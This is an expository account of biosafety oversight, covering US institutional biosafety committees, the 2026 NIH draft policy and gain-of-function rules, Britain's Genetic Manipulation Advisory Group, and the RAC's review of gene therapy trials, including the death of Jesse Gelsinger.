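In May 1987, a month before Strobel's test, the GAO sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with the NIH, and 261 replied. Most committees complied with the rules on paper. All had at least five members, and 93 percent of those at institutions bound by the Guidelines had two outside members. Committees at companies, which had mostly volunteered, often did better: 73 percent had adopted emergency plans, compared with 41 percent of the others. But the GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee, and those were probably the more careful firms.

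The chairs were less confident about research that never reached them. Thirty-five percent of chairs at institutions bound by the Guidelines, and 26 percent of those at companies, thought it at least somewhat likely that work needing review was going on without their committee's knowledge. The GAO partly checked this against an earlier survey, in which researchers at 25 universities had said they were considering releasing engineered organisms. At 16 of those universities, the IBC chair had reviewed no such proposal and expected none in the next two years. Some of the plans may have lapsed, but the chairman at Montana State had also said he had reviewed no such proposal and expected none, shortly before he learned about the elms.

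The survey also provides some evidence that committees changed research. Thirteen committees had reviewed 22 proposals for environmental release since 1980, rejecting some and requiring changes to others.

Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, tried another test in 2004. The Guidelines require institutions to release IBC minutes to anyone who asks, so Hammond requested them in 390 letters, according to Undark. Many institutions refused, and others had no minutes to send. Hammond recalls that the committee at Utah State University, a centre of research on potential biological weapons, had not met for about ten years, if it had ever met.

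Accounts of the results give different totals. The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds* describes a survey of 439 committees, of which fewer than 5 percent provided "adequate" public oversight. A news article republished in GMWatch's *breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005) reports that Hammond evaluated 218 committees, though that figure covers only colleges and universities. Hammond set the standard himself, and it measured openness. A university that sends no minutes may have a committee that never meets, or an active one that is unwilling to share its records.

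The NIH investigated the complaints, but its biotechnology office thought that many universities had misunderstood loosely written rules. That May, after a number of queries about minutes and public access to them, the office's director sent all the committees a memorandum, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004). Before its next survey, the Sunshine Project (2006) warned that it would file a complaint with the NIH against any committee that did not reply. By then, this campaign group was doing some of the checking that one might have expected the NIH to do.

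Academic researchers also surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that replied did not train their members, and that many broke the Guidelines by approving some projects through quick reviews without the full committee. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that experiments reached the committee. The institutions were reporting on themselves, and those with the worst records had little reason to reply, so actual compliance may well have been worse.

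The NIH steps in when it learns of a problem. In 2007 it decided that Virginia Tech's IBC was not working properly and made the members review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman, who joined the committee that year, says that researchers there had been used to "rubber-stamping". But the NIH does not routinely look for such problems. It offered institutions a checklist for assessing themselves, the *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee and Program of* (2009). Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency does not audit IBCs because "that isn't really our role as a funder". Incident reports also come from the institutions, so a laboratory that reports no accidents may be very safe or may just not be reporting them.

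In October 2021, Undark ran its own test by asking eight institutions around New York City for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually sent them, along with invitations, and a fifth had its minutes ready after almost five months. The three meetings Undark observed were better than these delays suggest. At Columbia University, for example, a community member questioned whether a laboratory studying both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses had good enough procedures to keep the two apart. Committees may, however, behave better when they expect a reporter.

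### Arguments about local control

One argument for local review is that committee members can visit the laboratory and may know whether the person running it is careful. Another is that a national committee reading every proposal would probably be slower. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, argues that institutions also have good reasons to run a strong committee, because a serious accident would harm them badly. She says that weak programmes are rare in her experience.

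Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has served on its IBC for 20 years, thinks his own committee works well but the system is badly designed. The institution that wants the grant also judges whether the experiment is safe, which Ebright calls a "built-in conflict of interest". He would replace the Guidelines with binding law, enforced by an agency that does not fund the research. The conflict can also reach individual members. Adelman chaired the committee while seeking tenure, which depended on the approval of senior colleagues, and he sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their plans were not good enough. He still came away believing that an IBC can work if it has a committed chair and the university's support.

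Some institutions now hire companies to run their institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). By 2022, three companies ran more than 1,000 IBCs, mainly for clinics and biotechnology firms. One charged about $6,000 a year, and another aimed to review a proposal within six working days. Critics point out that a company known for refusing proposals could lose customers. An executive at one of the companies replied that members' pay does not depend on how they vote and that rubber-stamping would ruin the firm's reputation. Both incentives are real, but careless approvals may not hurt a company's reputation, because clients may never notice them, while they notice refusals immediately.

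Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, go further than the NIH by requiring an IBC for all recombinant DNA work, whoever pays for it. In Boston, a separate city committee must also approve any research at the two highest biosafety levels. An official at Boston University told Undark that this causes delays and does not necessarily make anyone safer. The city's health commission replied that its inspections give the public an assurance that federal oversight cannot. Neither offered accident figures, and serious accidents are so rare that figures from one city would probably not show whether the extra review improves safety.

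### Public minutes and the draft policy of 2026

The NIH has since dealt with Hammond's original complaint by requiring institutions to post the minutes of every IBC meeting held on or after 1 June 2025 on a public website. Minutes can also show who sits on the committee. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2025), for example, list ten members who attended a November meeting and three who did not. Outsiders can now see whether a committee meets and who attends, but not whether researchers submit everything they should for review.

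NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy published on 19 August 2026, would replace the Guidelines altogether. Projects now need review if they use recombinant or synthetic genetic material, but under the draft they would need it if they involve a biohazard, meaning a known or potential risk to human health from a disease-causing microbe, a genetically modified organism, a toxin or an infectious protein. Laboratories that grow an unaltered dangerous virus would be covered for the first time, as would those that change a virus by growing it repeatedly in animals, without any gene splicing.

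The draft is also limited to laboratory research, and it drops genetically modified plants and any plant pathogen that does not cause human disease. It would still not cover Strobel's elm trees.

The draft would give low-risk work a lighter review. It keeps the standard grouping of microbes by danger, from group 1 (harmless to healthy adults) to group 4. A comparison table from NIH (2026) lists the main changes.

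| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by one member or a small group | Forbidden | Allowed for listed low-risk work |
| Lowering a project's containment | NIH must agree | IBC decides for group 2; NIH must agree to first requests for groups 3 and 4 |
| Assurance from the institution | Registers its IBC and updates the membership every year | Gives a written assurance, which NIH approves for up to four years |
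| Incident reports | Public on request under freedom of information law | Posted on the institution's website |

The change in the first row would permit, for some experiments, the quick reviews that the surveys of the 2000s counted as violations. This seems reasonable if it leaves members more time for dangerous projects, and the full committee would still receive a report of each approval. New or emerging microbes with no established containment level would go to both the NIH and the IBC.

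The draft would also create a national centre to collect confidential reports of near misses. The NIH would promise not to use these reports against an institution unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. Enforcement would otherwise change little. The loss of NIH funding would remain the main threat, and the draft does not appear to include routine audits. Comments closed on 19 October 2026. The final policy is to take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will apply until at least the spring of 2027.

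### The gain-of-function policy and its national review body

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger property, such as the ability to spread more easily, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. An earlier policy, from 2017, was meant to control the riskiest of this work, but an expert panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed only the experiments that funding agencies chose to refer to it. According to the magazine Reason (2025), the panel saw only a handful and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged.

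In May 2025 an executive order suspended federally funded work that might be dangerous and called for a new policy within 120 days. The policy (United States Government, 2026) came out on 20 July 2026, about ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The definition lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and applies if the work could also seriously damage society. Agencies may fund "potential" dangerous research, which only might produce one of these outcomes, after two further reviews.

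The first is local. A researcher must declare in writing whether her proposal meets either definition. If it might, she and an institutional review entity, a panel of at least five experts at her institution, weigh the risks and benefits before she applies. The policy encourages institutions to draw some members from the IBC. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and the review entity then write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.

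The agency sends these to a single national committee, the independent third-party review body, which should answer within 90 days. Its members are to be officials and outside experts with no conflicts of interest, in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. Its review is compulsory, but it does not have approval authority in the strict sense, because it makes a recommendation and the agency decides. It is less independent than its name suggests, because the agencies that fund the research are setting it up. To close the old gap, it may each year audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers said their work raised no concern.

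An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science funding. Institutions that receive federal money must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money by deception, so a false declaration could lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant. The policy does not cover institutions that take no federal money, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all research of the banned kind. The ban also generally excludes work done purely on a computer, including the design of new biological agents, but the White House science office is to convene a group to monitor advances that combine biology and AI.

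Some scientists who have long wanted tighter control are unhappy with the policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, thinks the policy is worded so vaguely that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to deter infectious disease research in general.

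The agencies had until 18 October 2026 to establish the national body. As of early December, they do not appear to have publicly announced doing so. They may have set it up quietly, since the policy requires the body to name its members but does not clearly require it to publish their names.

The delay matters because the suspension ends only when both the review body and the agencies' own guidance are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspended work cannot restart without this body, whereas research can continue unreviewed when an IBC fails to meet. In September the suspension still covered 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

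## Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, 1976 to 1984

Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) was a national committee that gave advice on each proposed experiment. Its members included trade unionists, scientists and employers. From August 1978, the law required both universities and companies to notify GMAG before starting an experiment. The American system, by contrast, leaves most decisions to local committees and binds only institutions that take federal money.

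### The Ashby and Williams reports

British officials were already worried about escaped microbes when the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA appeared. In March 1973 a laboratory technician in London had fallen ill with smallpox after watching someone harvest the virus. Doctors took 12 days to recognise the disease, and two people visiting another patient on her ward caught it and died. In *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, Russell (1984) partly credits this outbreak for the speed of the British response. A week after *Nature* printed the letter, the Advisory Board for the Research Councils announced a working party under Lord Ashby, the Master of Clare College, Cambridge. The Medical Research Council wrote confidentially to its laboratory directors and in effect banned the experiments named in the *Nature* letter.

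Ashby's report came out in January 1975, a month before Asilomar. His group wanted the work to continue under strict safeguards, with a code of practice, a central advisory service and biological safety officers in the laboratories. According to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, the group thought a statutory system would be unreasonably difficult to introduce. But the report did not rank experiments by danger, so a safety officer would have had little guidance. The science journalist Bernard Dixon complained that the group had not asked for even a voluntary pause while others worked out the safeguards.

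In August 1975 the government asked Sir Robert Williams, director of the Public Health Laboratory Service, to lead a second working party and draft the code. The working party had no union or employer members. Fred Mulley, the education secretary, defended this by arguing that a small group of experts would do the job best (Hansard, 1975). However, the group took evidence from unions and employers, and ASTMS, a union for scientific and technical staff, lobbied it for seats on the future central committee.

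The Williams report of August 1976 set out four categories of physical containment. The lightest was stricter than P2, the second of the four American levels, but the report did not ban any type of experiment outright. Laboratories were to proceed with experiments only with the "knowledge and agreement" of a central group, as Mulley summarised the plan in Hansard (1976). The scheme would be voluntary at first, and regulations would later make notification compulsory.

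### Who sat on GMAG

GMAG had 19 seats. Eight went to scientific and medical experts, four to trade unionists, four to representatives of the public interest, two to management and one to the chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, director of the CIBA Foundation. When Shirley Williams, Mulley's successor, named the first 13 members in December 1976, she had not yet filled the employees' seats, according to Hansard (1976). She had avoided appointing many scientists who used genetic manipulation because so few existed that they would effectively have regulated themselves.

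The Trades Union Congress (TUC) nominated the union members. The education department chose the public-interest members and did not publish its criteria. After two years it asked one of them, Jerome Ravetz, a historian and philosopher of science who had criticised official policy, to stand down for "balance and continuity". Continuity was a strange reason to give, because Ravetz wanted to stay and two of the other three public-interest members wanted to leave. The episode raises some doubt about how independent a public-interest member could be.

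### What a laboratory had to submit

A laboratory sent GMAG its experimental plan and details of its facilities and the training and experience of its scientists, technicians and safety officer. GMAG then advised which of the four categories the experiment belonged in. The Williams report gave only a few examples as a guide, so the group built up a kind of case law. GMAG could give two laboratories different advice on the same experiment if one had less experienced staff.

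This made the British rules easier to adjust. If someone developed a safer host strain, GMAG could take it into account in its next decision, whereas the NIH had to revise its Guidelines. But researchers could not look up the answer themselves, and GMAG had to read every proposal. The NIH had rejected central review partly because it expected too much work, but in Britain the load was manageable. By mid-February 1978, about 14 months after its first meeting, GMAG had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, or roughly seven a month. Thirty-one were for Category I, the lightest, 40 for Category II, 27 for Category III and four for Category IV.

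### The 1978 regulations

The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 created the Health and Safety Commission to oversee workplace safety and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to enforce it. The Commission's first draft of the regulations covered any activity "likely to alter" the genetic constitution of any organism. Critics pointed out that this could include making yoghurt and having children. The Commission arrived at a workable definition only after consulting GMAG.

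The final regulations took effect on 1 August 1978. They required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify both GMAG and the HSE. This included research students, whom the Act would not otherwise have covered as employees. The requirement applied regardless of who funded the work, so Britain closed the gap that Congress was still failing to close, without needing a new Act of Parliament.

GMAG had no approval authority, because the regulations did not require anyone to follow its advice. The advice still had legal weight. Taylor's *Regulatory oversight of the use of genetically modified organisms* explains that the 1974 Act required employers to protect workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, and that HSE inspectors could use GMAG's guidance to judge whether a laboratory was doing so. A laboratory that ignored the advice and then had an accident would have found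 it hard to defend itself in court.

Enforcement was weaker in practice. Inspectors had to visit before any Category III or IV work began, but the HSE had only three specialists in the field by January 1979 and no regular programme of return visits. A researcher with clearance for Category II could gradually move into Category III work without anyone noticing. Leo Abse, a Labour MP, claimed in June 1978 that GMAG was worried about a small minority of biologists who openly disregarded the safeguards and training. Shirley Williams did not dispute his claim in her reply, printed in Hansard's *Genetic engineering and manipulation* (1978), but said that the HSE would be responsible for ensuring that laboratories sought and followed GMAG's advice.

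### Brenner's scheme

At first both countries relied heavily on the idea that DNA from a close relative of humans was more dangerous. The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner proposed looking instead at each step between an escape from the laboratory and an injury. GMAG published a scheme based on his idea in *Nature* in November 1978, tried it alongside the existing system and later adopted it. The researcher had to estimate three things:

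1. Access: the chance that escaped bacteria would enter a person's body and reach tissue that they could affect.
2. Expression: the chance that the foreign gene would produce its protein there.
3. Damage: the chance that the protein would harm the person.

All three must happen for the gene to do harm, so the overall risk is the three chances multiplied. GMAG asked local safety committees only for order-of-magnitude estimates, and a technical panel made its own assessment before GMAG set the containment level.

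Suppose two laboratories put the human insulin gene into the same weakened strain of *E. coli*. One is an academic group that only wants copies of the gene to read its sequence. The other is a company that adds a bacterial control sequence so that the bacteria will make insulin. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Academic group | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
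| Expression | 1 in 1,000,000 | Almost certain |
| Damage, if the bacteria make insulin | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All three | 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

Under the American rules of 1976, both laboratories would have started at the same containment level because both were using human DNA. A laboratory making mouse insulin would have started at a lower level, although mouse insulin also works in people. Under Brenner's scheme, the company would need stricter precautions than the academic group, and the species would matter only if it changed one of the three estimates. Many academic experiments therefore moved to lower containment, but companies benefited less because they usually wanted the protein.

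Nobody knew the real probabilities. *Nature* reported that different people who tried the scheme gave widely different estimates but ranked the experiments in much the same order. The rankings were good enough to show which experiments needed more care, but not how much risk was acceptable. Francis Rolleston, who was responsible for regulating the research in Canada, argued that the public should help decide that.

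British guidance used versions of the scheme for many years. The University of York now tells its researchers that the scheme is no longer sufficient because in many cases it did not reliably indicate the right containment, especially as genetic modifications became more complex.

### The dispute over secrecy

Companies feared that describing an experiment to GMAG would count as publishing it and so prevent them from patenting the result. They also worried that members with connections to rival firms would learn their plans. To find a procedure that addressed these concerns, GMAG set up a subcommittee with a chairman and 13 members, ten of whom worked for drug and chemical companies.

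In December 1977 GMAG adopted a six-month trial in which a company could ask the chairman to treat a proposal as commercially sensitive. If he agreed, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a declaration of confidentiality would see it. According to Hansard (1978), the four TUC nominees abstained from the vote and at first did not sign, because they would not make a promise that might conflict with their duty to the workers they represented. Shirley Williams reported in Hansard's *Genetic manipulation* (1978) that by 16 February 1978 three of the four had signed and were discussing the confidential proposals with other members. GMAG also obtained an assurance that submitting a proposal would not count as prior disclosure under patent law.

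In 1979 a parliamentary subcommittee objected that GMAG now had "apparently first and second class members". The procedure affected only a few proposals, but they were the ones companies most wanted to keep private. Still, Shirley Williams was probably right that no other country had gone as far in regulating private research in the field, and companies might have resisted notification much harder without some protection for their secrets.

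### Did the union seats help or hinder?

Russell argues that GMAG's mixed membership gave it more legitimacy than the early RAC, which researchers in the field dominated, and that union support helped prevent wider public concern. The claim about union support is doubtful. Dixon (1975), in *Tailored genes*, was amazed by how restrained the British press had been about the Ashby report, almost two years before GMAG met. GMAG also worked largely in private, and the historian Susan Wright wrote that the British committees lacked "even an illusion of openness". The public may have been quiet partly because it knew very little about what was going on.

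Better evidence comes from a sister committee, the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, which dealt with known diseases and consisted only of experts. In February 1976 its inspector visited Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory at Birmingham University. The laboratory had no airlock or shower, but the inspector let this pass because he trusted Bedson's reputation as a careful virologist. In August 1978 a university photographer fell ill with smallpox. She died that September, and Bedson killed himself the same month. The findings on the outbreak became public because a union, ASTMS, published the confidential report. That December the government offered the unions a seat on the pathogens group, which it later reformed partly on GMAG's pattern. A union member might not have prevented the outbreak, since the mistake happened during an inspection, but the case shows why laboratory workers might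 not want to rely on one expert's opinion of another.

The complaint that GMAG slowed British science came mainly from industry. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry said that having to disclose plans put British researchers at a "grave disadvantage". The chemical company ICI wanted a professional body such as the HSE to take charge of GMAG. Yet both acknowledged that GMAG answered their submissions quickly.

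Scientists in each country also tended to compare their own rules with whichever foreign rules were most lenient for the experiments they wanted to do. In 1978 the American microbiologist Stanley Falkow told the NIH director that the American rules were making it impossible for American biologists to keep up with Europe. After the NIH loosened its rules, an influential British report on biotechnology warned that stricter controls at home could harm British industry.

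British containment requirements probably delayed some work, but they would have done so whoever sat on the committee. The union seats made the dispute over secrecy harder to settle, though most of it was over within about two months of the vote. This seems a fairly small drawback compared with the benefit of giving laboratory workers a say in risks they would be the first to face.

### The successor committee

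In March 1983 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that consultations on GMAG's future would begin shortly (Hansard, 1983). The government then decided to abolish the group. In Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group*, the junior minister Peter Brooke gave two reasons: experts increasingly agreed that the hazards, "though real", were smaller than people had feared, and industry was starting to use the technique on a large scale. The members' terms ended on 29 February 1984. The Health and Safety Commission set up an Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation in GMAG's place, so the body that advised laboratories now belonged to the safety regulator. The drug companies had asked for something close to this five years earlier.

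Sir Robert Williams became its first chairman. Taylor, who later served as its secretary, says its members came from employers and unions, with added scientific and medical experts. The unions therefore kept their seats, but the separate public-interest seats seem to have been dropped. The committee continued to issue guidance and advised the HSE on notifications.

New regulations in November 1989 extended the law from making modified organisms to using them and releasing them into the environment. Anyone planning a release had to give the HSE at least 90 days' notice. For low-risk laboratory work, a registered centre had only to carry out a risk assessment and, once a year, send in a list of the experiments it had done.

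## The US committee and gene therapy, from approval power to abolition

By 1982 the RAC had exempted most laboratory work with recombinant DNA, and it might have closed soon afterwards, as Britain's GMAG did. But it gained a second task, reviewing trials of human gene transfer. In these trials, doctors put genetic material into people's cells, usually in the hope of treating a disease. They deliver it with a vector, often a virus altered so that it cannot multiply. The RAC decided whether to approve trials until 1997, when it lost that authority. It continued to advise on individual trials until 2019, and its successor held its last meeting in September 2025.

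### Splicing Life and the Points to Consider

In June 1980 the leaders of national Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations wrote to President Carter to complain that no government body was examining the ethics of genetic engineering as a whole. A presidential commission on medical ethics took up the question. While it was working, the public learned of Martin Cline's unauthorised experiment.

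The commission's November 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, distinguished changes to ordinary body cells, which affect only the patient, from changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, which later generations could inherit. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), the commission rejected the view that gene splicing had opened a "Pandora's box" but recommended more oversight of the ethical issues. In 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged existing procedures adequate for treatments whose effects patients could not pass on.

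The NIH gave the work to the RAC, which in 1984 set up what became its Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee. In 1985 the subcommittee, chaired by the ethicist LeRoy Walters, drafted its "Points to Consider", a list of more than 100 questions for anyone proposing a trial. Some were technical, such as whether the new gene might reach the patient's reproductive cells. Others were ethical, such as how the researchers would choose among patients if more people volunteered than they could treat. The document covered only changes to body cells, and the RAC later refused to consider trials that would alter inheritable DNA or treat a fetus.

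The subcommittee finished this list well before anyone submitted a protocol, the written plan of a trial, so researchers could design their animal experiments around questions they knew they would face. The members could also debate standards while no dying patient or impatient colleague was waiting for a decision.

### The first approvals

Sources disagree about the date of the first approval, probably because permission came in several steps. In 1988 a team of NIH researchers, including Steven Rosenberg and French Anderson, asked to add a bacterial gene to white blood cells from patients with advanced melanoma and then return the cells. The gene was only a marker, meant to let the team find the cells later and see how long they survived, not to treat the cancer.

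The team delayed approval by being slow to give reviewers the safety data they wanted, for fear of spoiling its chances of publication. The full RAC voted for the trial in October 1988, the NIH director gave final permission in January 1989, and the first patient received the cells that May. The Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014) dates the first approval to 1988, which is correct for the committee's own vote. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) places the first review in 1989.

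The next trial, the first meant to treat a disease, was for children with severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID), who are born with almost no working immune system. The RAC voted on it in July 1990, though the Institute of Medicine's main account dates the approval to 1989, apparently by mistake. In September 1990, doctors treated a four-year-old girl who lacked an enzyme that immune cells need. They took some of her white blood cells, used a virus to add a working copy of the gene, and returned them. She was also taking the missing enzyme as a drug, so it was hard to tell how much the gene had helped.

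The marker trial is fairly good evidence that approval authority affected researchers. The trial's researchers were senior scientists at the agency that ran the committee, but they still could not start until they had satisfied the committee's reviewers.

### Sharing the work with the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, announced in 1984 that it would regulate gene therapy products. Anyone who wants to test an unlicensed product on people must first file an investigational new drug application. The FDA then has 30 days to let the trial start or put it on hold. This power comes from statutes and applies no matter who pays for the research, whereas the RAC's power came from a condition attached to research funding.

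A research team therefore had to satisfy both national bodies and two local ones: its IBC and an institutional review board, which protects research participants.

| Reviewer | Main concern | Did it meet in public? | Power over a trial after 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Safety of the patients and quality of the product | No | Could stop it |
| RAC | Science, safety and ethics, especially of new methods | Yes | Advice only |
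| Institutional review board | Welfare and informed consent of participants | No | Could refuse it |
| IBC | Danger to staff and other people from the modified material | Rarely | Could refuse it |

This arrangement was manageable while there were few trials. In the early 1990s the number grew quickly, and many proposals were very similar. The RAC came under strain, and researchers complained about the repeated reviews. In 1992 the NIH director allowed "compassionate use" for individual patients without the normal review, and in 1993 the NIH introduced a faster process for some protocols. By then the FDA had reviewed hundreds of proposals for cell and gene therapies.

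In 1995 an outside committee advised the NIH that gene transfer still deserved public scrutiny, but that the RAC should review only protocols that raised special concerns, such as those using new vectors. The same year, the NIH and the FDA agreed that the FDA would take primary responsibility for reviewing gene transfer trials. The two agencies would jointly decide which trials also needed public review by the RAC.

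In 1996 the NIH went further and proposed to abolish the RAC. In its notice, the NIH described this as part of a long process of giving up control of each part of the field once that part "reached maturity". After public opposition, the NIH kept the committee but removed its approval authority. Some accounts date this change to the 1995 agreement, but the revised NIH Guidelines did not confirm it until 1997. Researchers at institutions with NIH funding still had to submit their protocols, but only the FDA now gave federal approval.

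### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a shortage of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps the body get rid of ammonia. The severe form of the disease kills many affected boys soon after birth. Gelsinger had a mild form, which he controlled fairly well with drugs and a strict diet.

In 1999 Gelsinger joined a trial led by James Wilson at the University of Pennsylvania. The trial tested whether an adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, could safely carry a working OTC gene into the liver. Gelsinger did not expect it to cure him. On 13 September doctors injected about 38 trillion virus particles into the artery that supplies the liver. He was the eighteenth volunteer and the second to receive the highest dose. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

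The RAC had reviewed the plan in December 1995, while it still had approval authority. Two reviewers, one of them the geneticist Robert Erickson, thought the experiment too dangerous for volunteers whose disease was stable. The researchers had considered testing the treatment on dying babies, but an ethicist at the university advised against it because desperate parents might not be able to consent freely. The researchers agreed to inject the virus into a vein instead of the liver artery, and the RAC approved the trial. The FDA later judged the artery safer and had the researchers switch back to it. Nobody told the RAC, which the NIH was reorganising at the time.

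After the death, FDA investigators found that several earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions serious enough to halt the trial under its own rules. The researchers had continued the trial and had not promptly reported the reactions to the FDA. Gelsinger's blood ammonia had been above the trial's limit shortly before the injection. The consent form he signed did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of similar viruses, although the version the RAC saw in 1995 did. Wilson had a financial interest in Genovo, a gene therapy company he had founded.

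The researchers disputed some of these findings. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital in Washington each paid the government about $500,000 to settle claims over the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

### Whether approval authority would have prevented it

The RAC had approval authority in 1995 and used it to let the trial go ahead. If the committee had followed its two worried reviewers and excluded people with stable disease, Gelsinger could not have taken part and might have survived.

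If the RAC had also kept control over later changes, it might have blocked the return to injecting into the liver artery. This probably would not have helped, because much of an adenovirus dose injected into a vein ends up in the liver anyway, and the virus can set off a similar immune reaction.

The FDA had the power to halt the trial in 1999, and would have had good reason to do so if the researchers had promptly reported the earlier liver reactions. The lack of timely information was probably a bigger problem than the RAC's loss of power. Restoring the RAC's authority in 1997 would have made little difference unless researchers had also told it what was happening to their patients.

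The NIH Guidelines required researchers to immediately report serious adverse events (deaths, life-threatening reactions and other grave medical problems during a trial), but many did not. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked researchers who used adenoviruses to check their records. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported on time. Many of the patients were already very ill, so most of these events may have had nothing to do with the treatment, but someone had to see the reports together to judge that.

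Investigators had often sent the required reports to the FDA and not to the NIH. The FDA did not publish them and did not always share what it knew with the RAC. The committee had reviewed such reports since the early 1990s. From 1997 the NIH published tables of them with the minutes, but the tables omitted any reports the NIH had not received.

### What the NIH changed

In 2000 the NIH moved the RAC's public review ahead of the local reviews so that local committees could use its advice, such as a warning that a consent form understated a risk. That same year, the FDA announced a new plan for monitoring trials. Congress held hearings but passed no law.

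In 2004 the NIH and the FDA opened a public database, the Genetic Modification Clinical Research Information System (GeMCRIS). Researchers could report adverse events through it, and anyone could look up trials by disease, vector or gene. By summer 2013 it covered more than 1,000 protocols, with links to the RAC's discussions. A group of the RAC's clinical members also met every quarter to review all serious events possibly connected to a treatment. They looked for patterns across trials that a local committee with only one or two trials could not see.

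The FDA kept the power to act on such patterns. In 2003, after two children in a French trial developed leukaemia, it temporarily stopped American trials that used retroviruses, another kind of vector, to alter blood stem cells. It eased the restrictions later that year.

### How advisory review worked

By 2013 a protocol went through the following steps.

1. The researcher submitted the protocol to the NIH with answers to the Points to Consider, which had become Appendix M of the Guidelines.
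2. NIH staff sent a summary to the RAC's members. Each could ask questions, and each recommended for or against a public review.
3. Within 15 days of submission, the NIH told the researcher whether the protocol would have one. The Guidelines required recommendations from at least three members, but in practice the NIH waited for five. Another federal agency or the NIH director could also ask for a review.
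4. If the NIH selected the protocol, members sent written questions, and the researcher had to answer them before the meeting.
5. At one of the RAC's quarterly meetings, the researcher spoke for 15 to 20 minutes and then took questions. The NIH broadcast the meetings online and published the minutes.
6. The NIH sent the researcher a letter summarising the RAC's findings, with a similar letter to the local committees.

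Researchers did not have to follow the letter's advice, but institutions that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to complete the process, and the FDA and local committees considered the RAC's views in their own decisions. A researcher who ignored a serious criticism could expect to hear it again from these bodies, which could refuse the trial. Companies without NIH funding often submitted their protocols voluntarily, partly because they wanted to run trials at hospitals that the rules covered. An NIH official told the Institute of Medicine that very few protocols escaped the RAC's initial review.

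The share that went on to a public review fell steadily.

| Year | Protocols selected for public review |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 100 percent |
| 2002 | 37 percent |
| 2012 | 20 percent |
| After the 2016 changes | About 1 percent |

In 2019 the NIH said that "historically" only about 20 percent of protocols had received public review. That figure is accurate for the years around 2012 but understates the share that the RAC reviewed publicly in earlier years.

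### The criteria of 2014

In 2013 the NIH asked the Institute of Medicine whether the RAC still needed to review individual protocols. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of health law at Georgetown University, chaired the study. The recommendations, in the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014), would have limited public review to protocols that other bodies could not adequately assess and that met at least one of three criteria:

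- the trial would use a vector, gene or method of delivery for the first time in people;
- its safety data came from a new laboratory or animal model that nobody had yet shown to be reliable;
- the vector, gene or delivery method might have toxic effects that were not widely known, so that other reviewers would struggle to assess them.

The NIH director could also choose protocols that raised important social or ethical concerns. A new disease or a vulnerable group of patients would not count as novel under the criteria. Gelsinger's trial would probably have met the first criterion because it used a new gene, but the reviewers' worry about stable volunteers would not have been enough by itself.

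The study tested its criteria on three protocols that the RAC had recently chosen. One was for a late-stage trial of E10-A, an adenovirus carrying the gene for a protein that slows the growth of blood vessels in tumours. The trial would compare chemotherapy plus E10-A with chemotherapy alone in people with head and neck cancer. The RAC chose this protocol because E10-A was new to American trials. Members also wanted to discuss the design, including why the researchers had added chemotherapy drugs that the previous trial had not used.

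Under the proposed criteria, E10-A would not have had a public review. Researchers had already tested the gene, the virus and the way of giving it to patients. The safety data came from an established model, and researchers saw no uncertain toxic effects in the study. Skipping the review seems right, because the remaining questions were ordinary ones about a cancer trial, which the FDA could ask. A first trial for giant axonal neuropathy, a fatal nerve disease that begins in childhood, would still have gone to the RAC, because both the gene and the injection into the fluid around the brain and spinal cord were new.

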